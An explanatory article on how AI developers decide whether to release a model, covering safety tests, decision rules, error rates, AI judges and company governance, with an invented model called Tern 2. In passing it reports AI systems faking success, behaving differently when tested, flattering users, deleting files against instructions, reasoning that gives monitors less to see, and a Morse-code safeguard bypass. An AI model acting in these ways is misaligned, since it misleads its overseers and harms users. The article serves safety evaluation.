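# Deciding whether to release an AI model: safety gates, their errors and their records

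## What is a release gate, and what can it decide?

A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before its developer deploys it. Someone compares evidence about the model, mostly test results, with a set of conditions the model must meet. AI models need this more than most products do because their behaviour comes from training, and developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. A gate can err by letting a dangerous model through or by holding back one that would have done no harm.

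### Where gates came from

In the 1960s NASA divided its large projects into phases and reviewed each phase before the next could start. Commercial firms later used the same approach to develop new products. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper (1994) judged that these "stage-gate" systems had mostly helped the firms that used them, but found them slow and bureaucratic. Cooper proposed that the decision at a gate could depend on the situation.

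Software companies gate their releases too. Google's *Release Engineering*, a chapter on how the company ships its programs, lists deploying a new release among the operations that only certain people may perform. Google's engineers rerun the tests on the exact version they are about to ship, because late fixes may have produced code that exists nowhere else, and they keep a record showing that the tests passed. They release a large service to one cluster of machines first, then to more. Some teams deploy every build that passes all its tests.

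That last habit works badly for AI. A programmer testing a function usually knows the right output, while a language model accepts any text, in any form a user can think of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A pass at an AI gate is therefore weaker evidence than a pass in ordinary software.

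In September 2023, AI developers began to publish their own safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks a developer tests for and what must hold before it develops or deploys a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, nine of which stated conditions for halting a deployment. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a deployed model can do, such as trained refusals, classifiers that detect misuse, limits on access, and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical rule, under which the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring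 if a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### A candidate and its tests

Tern 2, an invented model, is a chat and coding assistant meant to replace Tern 1. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Users never interact with the weights alone, because engineers add standing instructions, a classifier that screens conversations about biology, and limits on how much any one account can do. The candidate for release is the weights and these additions together, in one specific version with its settings. If the engineers replace the classifier with a cheaper one, they have a new candidate, and earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

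The first tests measure capability, meaning what Tern 2 can do when someone tries hard to make it perform. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model, includes a virology test on which human experts scored 22% and gpt-oss-120b, one of the comparison models, scored 40.7%. A score like that shows that a model has knowledge a would-be attacker might want, though not that it would help anyone make a weapon. A similar score could put Tern 2 over a capability threshold.

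Propensity tests measure what the model tends to do, including when nobody is pushing it towards harm. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers one propensity, dishonesty, which it defines as output that contradicts what the model has learned. Tern 2's developer might give it a programming task that cannot be completed and count how often it fakes success. However, models increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Good behaviour in tests may therefore not carry over to real use.

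Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections hold up under attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, schedules regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the schedule are good enough. In the first step, the developer should turn rules for users into requirements for the safeguards. For example, if a usage policy forbids users to mount cyberattacks with the model, the developer might require that the safeguards *prevent* users from doing so, which testers can check. The *Principles* also distinguishes safeguards inside the system, such as refusals and filters, from those that keep bad actors out altogether and those that keep the other safeguards working as new attacks appear.

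A gate may need all three kinds because each can miss problems that another would catch. Suppose Tern 2 scores above the virology threshold and behaves well when left alone, but testers can fool its classifier by writing in Morse code. A developer that looked only at capability and propensity would know that the model has dangerous knowledge, but not whether a stranger could extract it. Or suppose the classifier works, but Tern 2 sometimes deletes files that its user told it to leave alone. A misuse classifier is unlikely to catch that, since the user asked for nothing wrong. The capability result also determines how strong the other two results need to be. If Tern 2 knew almost no virology, a weak biology classifier would hardly matter.

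Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) state this as a rule of thumb in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*: a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. To deploy such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behaviour. They counted resistance to malicious users as part of a model's alignment, which makes it a propensity. Treating safeguards separately makes more sense now that much of the protection comes from classifiers outside the model, which a developer can change without changing the model's weights.

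Some tests at a gate look for problems less serious than catastrophe. The developer will also compare Tern 2 with Tern 1 and look for regressions, measures on which the newer model does worse. Tern 2 might write better code but give worse answers to people in distress, and an average over all tests could hide that. For this reason, *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that a high test score should be one input to the release decision, and that failing a mandatory control should block release however good the other results are.

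### Release, block, escalate

Once the results are in, the gate has three possible outcomes: release, which deploys the candidate; block, which holds it back; and escalate, which sends the case on for more evidence, stronger safeguards or a more senior person's judgement.

Other fields use different words for much the same outcomes. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which covers applications built on language models, uses "promote", "rollback" and "hold". A build that narrowly misses a threshold is held for engineers to review, and one that falls far short, for instance below 70% of a target, fails at once. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. They add a fourth outcome, "not evaluable", for cases with no usable evidence, and their rules never count missing evidence as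 a pass. For Tern 2, "not evaluable" would be a reason to escalate. If the contractor who was to attack the biology classifier never delivered its results, nobody would know whether the classifier works, even though no failures had been reported.

After a block, the developer can retrain Tern 2 or strengthen the classifier and submit the result as a new candidate. Escalation keeps the candidate out of use until it is resolved, so a months-long escalation has the same effect on users as a block. Escalation can also end in restricted release, which means deployment to certain users, for certain uses or functions, or on condition of added safeguards. For example, the developer might first release Tern 2 to a few hundred vetted customers with its biology features switched off.

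Whatever the outcome, the decision produces an audit record, which is the stored evidence, thresholds, exceptions, approvals and reasons that someone could later use to reconstruct the decision. This record usually stays inside the company. If the model is released, the developer will often also publish a system card, which reports the safety tests and the safeguards.

### The two errors

Suppose we know whether Tern 2 meets the safety standard. Once any escalation is resolved, there are four possibilities.

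| | Released | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe: meets the standard** | Correct release | False block |
| **Unsafe: does not meet the standard** | False release | Correct block |

A false release deploys a candidate that does not meet the safety standard, and a false block holds back one that does. Both errors are defined by the candidate's actual safety rather than its test results, because a model can pass every test and still be unsafe, or fail a test and be safe. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), a mathematical study of release gates, likewise treats "acceptable" as a property of the candidate that tests detect only imperfectly.

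The terms for errors vary widely. *The Price of Correlated Tests* uses "miss" when an unacceptable candidate passes a single test and "false alarm" when an acceptable one fails it; a gate that combines several tests has its own error rates. *Bounded Loops* (2026), on automated agents whose work has to pass a check, uses "false accept" and "false reject", and requires anyone describing a gate to report both rates. Either rate alone can look perfect when the gate is useless, because a gate that rejects everything never makes a false accept and one that accepts everything never makes a false reject. A developer who reports only how many dangerous models a gate stopped therefore hasn't shown that the gate is useful. How much of one error to tolerate to avoid the other is a separate question that requires numbers to answer.

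Whether a decision counts as a false block or a false release depends on the standard. Suppose Tern 2's safeguards stop 97 of every 100 attacks that expert testers try. If the standard requires 95, Tern 2 is safe in the table's sense, and blocking it would be a false block. If the standard requires 99, Tern 2 is unsafe, and releasing it would be a false release. Whoever sets the standard therefore decides which outcomes count as mistakes. A developer with a lax standard can release a harmful model without making a false release by its own count, and the table won't show that the standard was too lax.

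The standard may also change. Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Tern 2 could fail such a test in January and pass it in June because a rival had released a more dangerous model in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. The report, published in February 2026, also found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release.

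### What falls outside the gate

Some writers use "gate" for something much smaller. In *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), a study of AI agents that help people manipulate a partner or friend, the gate is a filter that checks each response after the model is deployed. It replaces a response with a brief refusal if the response scores high enough for harm or contains one of a list of high-risk tactics. A release gate decides on the whole model, so a mistake affects every conversation the model goes on to have, rather than just one. The filter is part of the candidate for release, so the release gate includes testing it.

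A gate at public launch also misses whatever happened earlier. Before any customer sees Tern 2, it may spend weeks writing code for the developer's engineers. This is internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's staff and systems, and some models are never deployed any other way. Staff are less likely than strangers to want help with a weapon, but a model used internally may work close to the company's source code and security systems, so bad propensities matter more than in a public release. A few rules do apply at this stage. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards during development for models at its highest threshold, regardless of deployment plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for infrastructure to inform outside authorities of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

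### Hosted models and open weights

There are degrees of public release. A hosted model's weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* treats these as separate types of release with separate recommendations, and the difference matters a lot for a release gate.

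A developer that hosts its model can reverse the decision to release it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host can still do after launch: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. Websites that distribute a model can take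 it down, which will stop many casual users but won't affect copies already downloaded.

Withdrawing a hosted model only partly remedies a false release, because someone has to notice the problem first and withdrawal doesn't undo the harm already done. Still, it can keep the false release short. With open weights, the gate is close to the last point at which the developer has any control. This doesn't justify blocking every open-weight model, because a false block also does more harm when it prevents researchers from studying a model freely and people from running it privately on their own computers.

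Publishing the weights also changes what the developer has to evaluate before release. A user who runs Tern 2 at home can switch off the biology classifier, because it is a separate program, and can train the model further until its refusals disappear. The developer therefore has to evaluate Tern 2 without its outer safeguards and with the changes a hostile user might make. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in roughly this way before publishing it. It trained versions of the model for harmful purposes and reported that these versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. Casper and colleagues also recommend staged deployment, in which a developer offers partial access first and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

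## How are test results turned into a decision?

Tern 2's tests might produce several hundred numbers, and the gate needs a rule for turning them into a decision to release, block or escalate. The rule usually has four parts: minimum scores, a comparison with the model already in use, a list of failures that block release regardless of other results, and instructions for handling missing evidence. Most of the worked examples below come from people who build products on top of language models, because they have written some of the most explicit rules.

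The order of the checks matters because some results need no interpretation. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a gate for AI systems that help investigate financial crime. Investigators first agree on the right answers to a set of test cases. Software then checks each output for format and policy errors, compares it with the reference answer, and passes it to several AI models that score it against a rubric the investigators wrote. An output missing a required field fails the format check, regardless of how the AI models would score it. The gate promotes the new version or rolls it back only after these checks, and monitoring continues after deployment.

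### Floors and comparisons

A floor is a score the candidate must reach however other models perform. The marketing assistant in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* had to succeed at 80% of its tasks, keep track of the conversation in 90% of multi-turn research tests, pass 95% of safety tests and cite evidence in 80% of the answers that needed it. It also had to deliver 95% of its responses within 15 seconds. A build that missed any of these floors could not go forward automatically.

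The developer based these floors largely on the assistant's past performance. Earlier versions had succeeded at 92–95% of tasks, and the developer set the floor at 80% to leave some slack. A floor chosen this way will detect that something has broken, but it doesn't show whether 80% is good enough for the users. The line for outright rejection, at 70% of each target, has a similar weakness. For safety, where the target is 95%, that line is 66.5%, so a build that failed a third of its safety tests, more than six times the 5% the target allows, would still only go to review.

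Floors also miss a decline that happens above them. If Tern 1 handled 99% of safety tests correctly and Tern 2 handles 96%, Tern 2 still clears a 95% floor, despite failing four times as often. A comparison with the old model can catch this, but small declines can add up. If the rule tolerates a drop of three points per release, the model could get 15 points worse over five releases and pass every time, so a gate needs both a floor and a comparison.

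The decision can also depend on the baseline, the earlier model that the new one is compared with. The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour against Opus 5 and an improvement over Mythos 5. Under a rule that forbade regressions on this measure, the model would fail if the baseline were Opus 5 and pass if it were Mythos 5. Fixing the baseline before testing prevents a developer from choosing the more flattering one afterwards.

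### How an average hides a failure

The first two builds in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* succeeded at every task, never lost track of a conversation and passed 97% of safety tests, but they cited evidence in only half the cases that required it. The gate rejected both builds because 50% was below the rejection threshold for evidence, even though their average score across the four measures was 87%. When the developer reran the decisions without the evidence rule, all 38 test runs passed.

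An ordinary average lets a good score make up for a bad one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* tries to limit this by using a geometric mean. Its index scores an AI agent from 0 to 100 on four things: how the agent behaves in tests; the quality of the instructions, documents and tools it works with; the evidence that it complies with the relevant rules; and the organisation's ability to monitor and control it. The index then multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. An agent needs 65 to count as "ready with caveats" and 85 to count as "ready".

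Here are two invented versions of Tern 2 under that scheme.

| | Behaviour | Context | Compliance | Governance | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | 95 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 73.8 | 62.6 |
| **Version B** | 92 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Version A has almost no governance, with no owner and nobody able to roll it back. Its score is well above 65 with the ordinary mean but below 65 with the geometric mean. Version B's score is excellent with either. But suppose Version B deleted a customer's entire database in one of its 200 behaviour tests. Its behaviour score of 92 is an average over those tests, so one failure barely changes it, and the failure would stay hidden whichever mean was used to combine the scores.

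Version B triggers a hard block, a condition that prevents release whatever the total score. The index's hard blocks include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of the limits on tool use, hallucination resistance below a set floor, missing mandatory compliance evidence, and too little capability for the risk of the job. If any of them applies, the index caps the score at 64, one point below the review threshold. Version B drops from 90 to 64 and stays there until someone fixes the fault. The software also reports the uncapped score, because the capped score would hide any progress between versions.

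The paper's own experiment shows the problem with averaging. It scored twelve combinations of model, subject and set-up, then gave each a separate exam with new test cases. A weak model in a well-designed healthcare set-up scored 52 for behaviour and 92 or 93 for everything else. Its ordinary mean was 82.3, but it failed its exam, while a finance agent with a mean of 80.5 passed. The geometric mean did better, but it only tied the two at 80.0 and still rated the failing agent "ready with caveats". Too little capability was on the list of hard blocks, but that block did not apply to this agent, so hard blocks also depend on setting the right thresholds.

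The experiment provides little evidence about whether the cap itself works. The paper attributes a rise in the index's AUROC from 0.97 to 0.98 to the cap. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen agent that failed its exam had scored lower than a randomly chosen one that passed; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all six agents with a hard block had already scored below 57 without the cap, so capping them at 64 changed none of the twelve scores and could not have changed their ranking. The author also works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the index. The argument for hard blocks is still strong, but it rests more on the arithmetic of averages than on this data.

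Hard blocks can also reject acceptable candidates. Suppose a gate has eight hard blocks, and each wrongly applies to 2% of acceptable candidates. If those mistakes are independent, the gate will reject about 15% of acceptable candidates. A short list of conditions that nobody would want to give up in exchange for better results elsewhere is easier to defend than a long one.

### When the evidence is missing

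Suppose Tern 2's developer runs 1,000 attacks against it and has another AI model, the judge, grade the responses. The judge returns no usable grade for 50 responses and grades 940 of the other 950 as safe. If the developer leaves out the 50 ungraded responses, Tern 2 scores 98.9%. If all 50 were unsafe, the score would be 94.0%. If the minimum score is 95%, the decision depends on those 50 responses.

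Missing grades are probably not a random sample. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing the safety of models that handle several kinds of media, researchers drew 170 responses to check an AI judge against people. Content-policy blocks left 30 of them without a valid grade from the judge, and those may well be among the responses a safety team would most want graded. Even a strong judge can leave gaps. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid judgment for 979 of 21,600 responses.

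A fail-closed rule treats missing evidence as a reason to withhold release. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* marks an agent as incomplete and keeps it below the release line until the evidence arrives. AGO, a gate for document question-answering by Zeloni and colleagues, applies the same rule to its judge, which must return a score between 0 and 1. AGO corrects a tiny overshoot such as 1.005, but it treats any other out-of-range score or non-numeric reply as a failed check and sends the case to a person. It never records a failed check as zero, because the reviewer would mistake that for a real score and look for a fault in the product instead of the test.

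### The AGO rule, step by step

An IT consulting firm uses AGO, and its consultants have to defend each decision to a client. AGO's outcomes are "promote" (release), "manual review" (escalate), "block", and "not evaluable" for a case with no results.

The decision begins with single test cases. AGO checks the answer to each question in several ways, and the client's settings put each check in one of three modes: observe, review or block. A failed check in observe mode only appears in the report. A failure in review mode sends the case to a person, and a failure in block mode blocks it. Some failures block the case in any mode, including leaked personal data or passwords, a citation of the wrong document, and signs that someone has hidden instructions in the text. This protects against careless settings. If a consultant accidentally puts the personal-data check in observe mode, a leak will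 still block the case.

AGO then combines the results of the cases. One blocked case blocks the whole version. If AGO can't evaluate any of the cases, the version is not evaluable. Otherwise, the version goes to manual review if any case needs review or could not be evaluated. AGO promotes a version automatically only if every case passes. This rule is so strict that a version with a 99% chance of passing each case would pass all of 100 independent cases only 37% of the time. People will therefore have to look at most versions, and they will need help judging whether a few failures are normal.

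For that, AGO calculates a regression risk. This is the probability, given the test results, that the candidate's true pass rate is more than three percentage points below the baseline's:

ρ = P(candidate's rate < baseline's rate − 0.03 | results)

By default, a risk of 0.5 or more leads to manual review, and a risk of 0.8 or more leads to a block. The user can change the three points and both thresholds. The result can make the decision more cautious but cannot cancel a hard block.

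Suppose a baseline passes 95 of 100 cases and a candidate passes 90. AGO starts from a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test. After the test, the estimate of the baseline's pass rate has a mean of 96/102, or 94.1%, and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The candidate's has a mean of 91/102, or 89.2%, and a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The estimated gap is therefore about 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The tolerated gap of 3 points is half a standard deviation below that estimate, so under a normal distribution there is a 69% probability that the true gap is larger than tolerated. This probability is the risk, and at 0.69 it is high enough that the candidate goes to review.

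If there were ten times as many cases and the percentages stayed the same, the gap would still be 5.0 points, but its uncertainty would shrink to 1.2 points. The tolerated gap would then be 1.7 standard deviations below the estimate, and the risk would rise to about 0.95.

| Baseline passes | Candidate passes | Regression risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | below 0.2 | promote |
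| 95 of 100 | 92 of 100 | just under 0.5 | promote |
| 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.69 | manual review |
| 950 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.95 | block |

These examples treat all the cases as one group. AGO usually divides them into groups, such as general and critical questions, and weights each group by its share of the test set. The overall pass rate can therefore hide a large drop in one group. If critical questions make up a fifth of the cases, a 15-point drop in the candidate's pass rate on them would lower the overall rate by only three points. But AGO also reports each group's results separately, and Zeloni and colleagues suggest that a later version could set a separate tolerance for each group.

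The method also treats the two test runs as independent, even though both models usually answer the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues defend this as cautious, because it exaggerates the uncertainty and so sends more versions to human review. They are right about a candidate that seems about as good as the old model, but for one that seems clearly worse, the extra uncertainty pulls the risk down towards 0.5 and can turn a block into a review.

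### How often the rule gets it wrong

Zeloni and colleagues tested the regression calculation on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They gave the baseline a pass rate of 80–90%, depending on the type of question, and made the candidate five points worse, equally good or five points better. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times with test sets of 20 to 200 cases. They compared AGO with a naive gate, which promotes a candidate if its observed pass rate is no more than three points below the baseline's.

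The table gives some results for AGO's stricter profile, which sends candidates to review starting at a risk of 0.40 instead of 0.50. All figures are percentages of the simulated candidates.

| Candidate's true quality | Cases | Naive gate promotes | AGO promotes | AGO reviews | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five points worse** | 20 | 41.8 | 33.0 | 47.3 | 19.7 |
| | 100 | 38.4 | 29.9 | 42.5 | 27.6 |
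| | 200 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 41.6 | 36.2 |
| **Unchanged** | 20 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 38.3 | 10.3 |
| | 100 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 25.2 | 4.8 |
| | 200 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 21.1 | 2.7 |
| **Five points better** | 20 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 24.4 | 4.1 |
| | 100 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| | 200 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Over all the sizes tested, AGO promoted 22.2–35.1% of the candidates that had got worse, and the naive gate promoted 29.3–41.8%. AGO's lower rate came with false alarms, as it blocked or sent to review 23.8–48.6% of the unchanged candidates. At 200 cases, the largest size, more than a fifth of the worse candidates were still promoted, mostly because of noise. With 200 cases per model, chance alone moves the observed difference by about 3.6 points in either direction, while a five-point decline exceeds the tolerance by only two points.

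AGO's default profile did no better than the naive gate. It promoted 29.8–43.9% of the worse candidates and raised false alarms for 17.0–39.4% of the unchanged ones. The table of worked examples suggests why. A risk of 0.5 means the candidate is as likely as not to have fallen by more than three points, which is roughly what an observed drop of three points implies. The default profile's threshold is therefore almost the same as the naive gate's.

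The stricter profile improves on this mainly because its review threshold is lower. Zeloni and colleagues give the same explanation for the difference between the two profiles, since both saw identical data. With 200 cases, a naive gate that tolerated a drop of two points instead of three would promote about 22% of the worse candidates and 75% of the unchanged ones. These rates, estimated with a normal approximation, are very close to AGO's results. The probability is still useful, because it distinguishes a candidate that needs review from one that is almost certainly worse. But a team that already has a simple rule could get much of the protection by tightening it.

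The simulation also covers only this one calculation. The full AGO rule sends a version to human reviewers after a single failed case, and nearly all of these simulated versions would have had several. Whether an unsafe version is promoted in real use then depends on what the reviewers do, so the 22–35% is better read as the share of worse versions for which they would have seen reassuring statistics. A smaller problem is that the simulated gate estimated each risk from only 121 random draws, so a true risk of 0.69 could easily be estimated anywhere from 0.61 to 0.77.

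### Checking the judge

These calculations assume that each pass or fail is correct, but those grades often come from an AI judge. If the judge misses half of all unsafe answers, a model that is safe in 92% of tests will score 96% and meet a 95% minimum. Adding more test cases will make the wrong score look more certain without correcting it.

Zeloni and colleagues tested two judges on 1,200 answers each, 100 from each of twelve public collections of questions and documents. Each judge scored whether the documents supported the answer. The cheaper judge, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of 0.603, meaning that, given one supported and one unsupported answer, it would score the supported one higher about 60% of the time. The more expensive gpt-4o reached 0.783, but its AUROC varied by subject, from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on the best collection. AGO counts an answer as supported if the judge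 scores it at 0.8 or more. At that cut-off, gpt-4o's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with the reference labels on one collection but were almost worthless on another, where the correlation was 0.04.

The cheap judge returned every score in the right format, with a plausible explanation, so nothing in its output would have revealed the problem. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found the same in a small trial with a different model. That judge made no formatting errors in 54 cases, yet for most types of question it agreed with the human labels about as often as a judge that always gave the most common answer. A developer who checks only that the judge is running will miss this kind of failure.

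Both of AGO's judges are now old models, and the reference labels also came from AI models, although the makers of the collections had calibrated these labels against people. Newer judges can do much better. In *SciIntBench*, three people independently labelled about 1,000 responses, and GPT-5.5 agreed with their majority 90.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 91.5% of the time, not counting the responses it failed to grade. Agreement was lowest for prompts whose purpose was disguised, and people who want to misuse a model have every reason to write such prompts. High overall agreement may not hold for the cases that matter most to a safety gate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that AI judges differed most from people on safety measures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' performance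 often fell to near chance when the attacks or the model under test differed from those used to validate them.

That last result is a problem for a release gate because the candidate is always a new model. A judge that graded Tern 1 accurately may grade Tern 2 less accurately because its style is different. AGO therefore requires the judge to pass a separate test for each new field of use. Two people independently label at least 100 cases, including some borderline ones, and "good" and "bad" must each make up at least 30% of the labels. Until the judge has done well enough on these cases, its scores can send a case to review but can't block it. If the judge's provider changes the model, the approval lapses and the judge must be tested again.

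People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. *MUSE* measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a response fully complied with a harmful request, kappa was 0.61 between the AI judge and a human, and only 0.56 between two humans. Requiring 0.9 from the judge on this question would make no sense, and a clearer definition of compliance would help more than a better judge.

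A low kappa can also mean that two checks measure different things. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, an AI judge and the gate barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.13. The judge read only the text of each response, while the gate also failed responses that arrived too late or came from the wrong part of the system. The judge caught poor answers that the gate's fixed checks had passed, so dropping either one because they disagreed would have meant missing some failures.

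### From document search to frontier models

AGO's test cases resemble the questions customers will ask, reference answers often exist, and one more wrong answer in a hundred does modest harm. None of these conditions holds when a developer assesses whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

The biggest difference from AGO, where the only worry is a decline in the pass rate, is that a higher score on a test of dangerous capability is a cause for concern. The comparison with the previous model therefore has to look for an increase. Pass rates are also a poor guide when an attacker can choose the questions and try again. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will fail at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model released in September 2026, therefore includes results for repeated attacks. With 15 attempts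 per scenario, malicious instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for the model's predecessor.

Frontier developers also use numbers to inform a judgement, where AGO would decide by the numbers alone. Anthropic set thresholds for notable results in its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. On two long virology tasks the threshold was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, where experts had averaged 0.22. On a third test, designing DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, which was short of even the lower level of concern. Anthropic did not add up these results. It doubted that the DNA test was a good guide to whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and it also drew on the views of experts who had used the model. A strict cut-off on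 a test that may measure the wrong thing would only have made the decision look more precise than it was.

The rule that missing evidence should lead to more protection carries over well to AI models. Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training to make known weapons, so it applied the safeguards required for a model that had. In August, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

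Another of Anthropic's results is harder to reconcile with the rule. With its safety training removed, the model scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive, because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets, and released the model. These are real weaknesses, but under AGO's logic an inconclusive result is a reason to escalate, and the rules for a frontier gate should specify in advance what happens after such a result.

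Hard blocks carry over too, if the developer decides beforehand which results can't be traded off against others. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely, but for the public release it weighed one result against another. It found that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information than its predecessor's had, and released the model anyway, partly because Astra respected restrictions better in tests. That may have been the right decision, but a hard block would not have let a better result on one measure make up for a worse result on another. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days with the model and found that it often showed awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The results from tests and monitoring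 are therefore connected, because a developer has to rely more on monitoring when the evidence from tests is weaker.

AGO's regression risk would be a useful addition to frontier reports. In Astra's image tests, OpenAI dismissed a decline on hateful content as not statistically significant. The invented fall from 95 to 90 passes in 100 isn't significant at the usual 5% level either, but there is about a 90% chance that the candidate is worse and a 69% chance that it is worse by more than three points. A lack of significance often means only that the test was small. Reporting the probability of a decline that matters would help readers distinguish a test that shows no meaningful decline from one too small to rule it out.

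No such rule helps with behaviour that nobody thought to test. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not caught, and it paused access until it had written new tests and added monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The developer of the marketing assistant faced a milder form of the problem and turned failures found in use into new test cases, expanding the set from 59 to 133 in four weeks. A frontier developer can do the same, but each new test comes after the failure that prompted it.

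## Who inside an AI company makes the decision?

Tests at a frontier gate seldom settle whether to release a model, so the outcome depends on who reads the results and who has the power to act on them. Safety frameworks differ on who gathers the evidence, who gives advice, who decides, and who can overrule the decision or must be told about it. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures for an ordinary release and for one special case each.

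| Decision | Gathers the evidence | Advises | Decides | Can overrule, or is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: release** | Staff, in two reports | A group of company leaders whom the chief executive appoints | The chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision |
| **OpenAI: frontier training run** | The team training the model | A colleague who writes a dissent | Senior leaders, each with a veto | A board committee can read the case |
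| **Anthropic: release** | Staff, in a risk assessment | Experts whom the company consults | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told |
| **Anthropic: release justified largely by risks that other developers already pose** | As above | As above | The same two people, if the board and the trust approve | The board and the trust can each refuse |

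### OpenAI: a group advises, the chief executive decides

Suppose OpenAI had developed Tern 2. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High threshold and a higher Critical threshold. The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If Tern 2 gave worse answers than Tern 1 to people in distress, OpenAI would need another process to deal with it.

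The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to big changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as publishing its weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the framework applies. This is one of the few questions on which the group has the final say.

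Staff first run automated tests on a version of Tern 2 that hardly ever refuses, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. OpenAI has set "indicative thresholds" in advance for these tests, scores suggesting that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results, and anything that affects how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the advisory group.

If Tern 2 scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend nothing further. If it scores above them, the group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and call for safeguards, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. The group doesn't have to follow the score in either case, because OpenAI bases the finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including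 how good the tests were.

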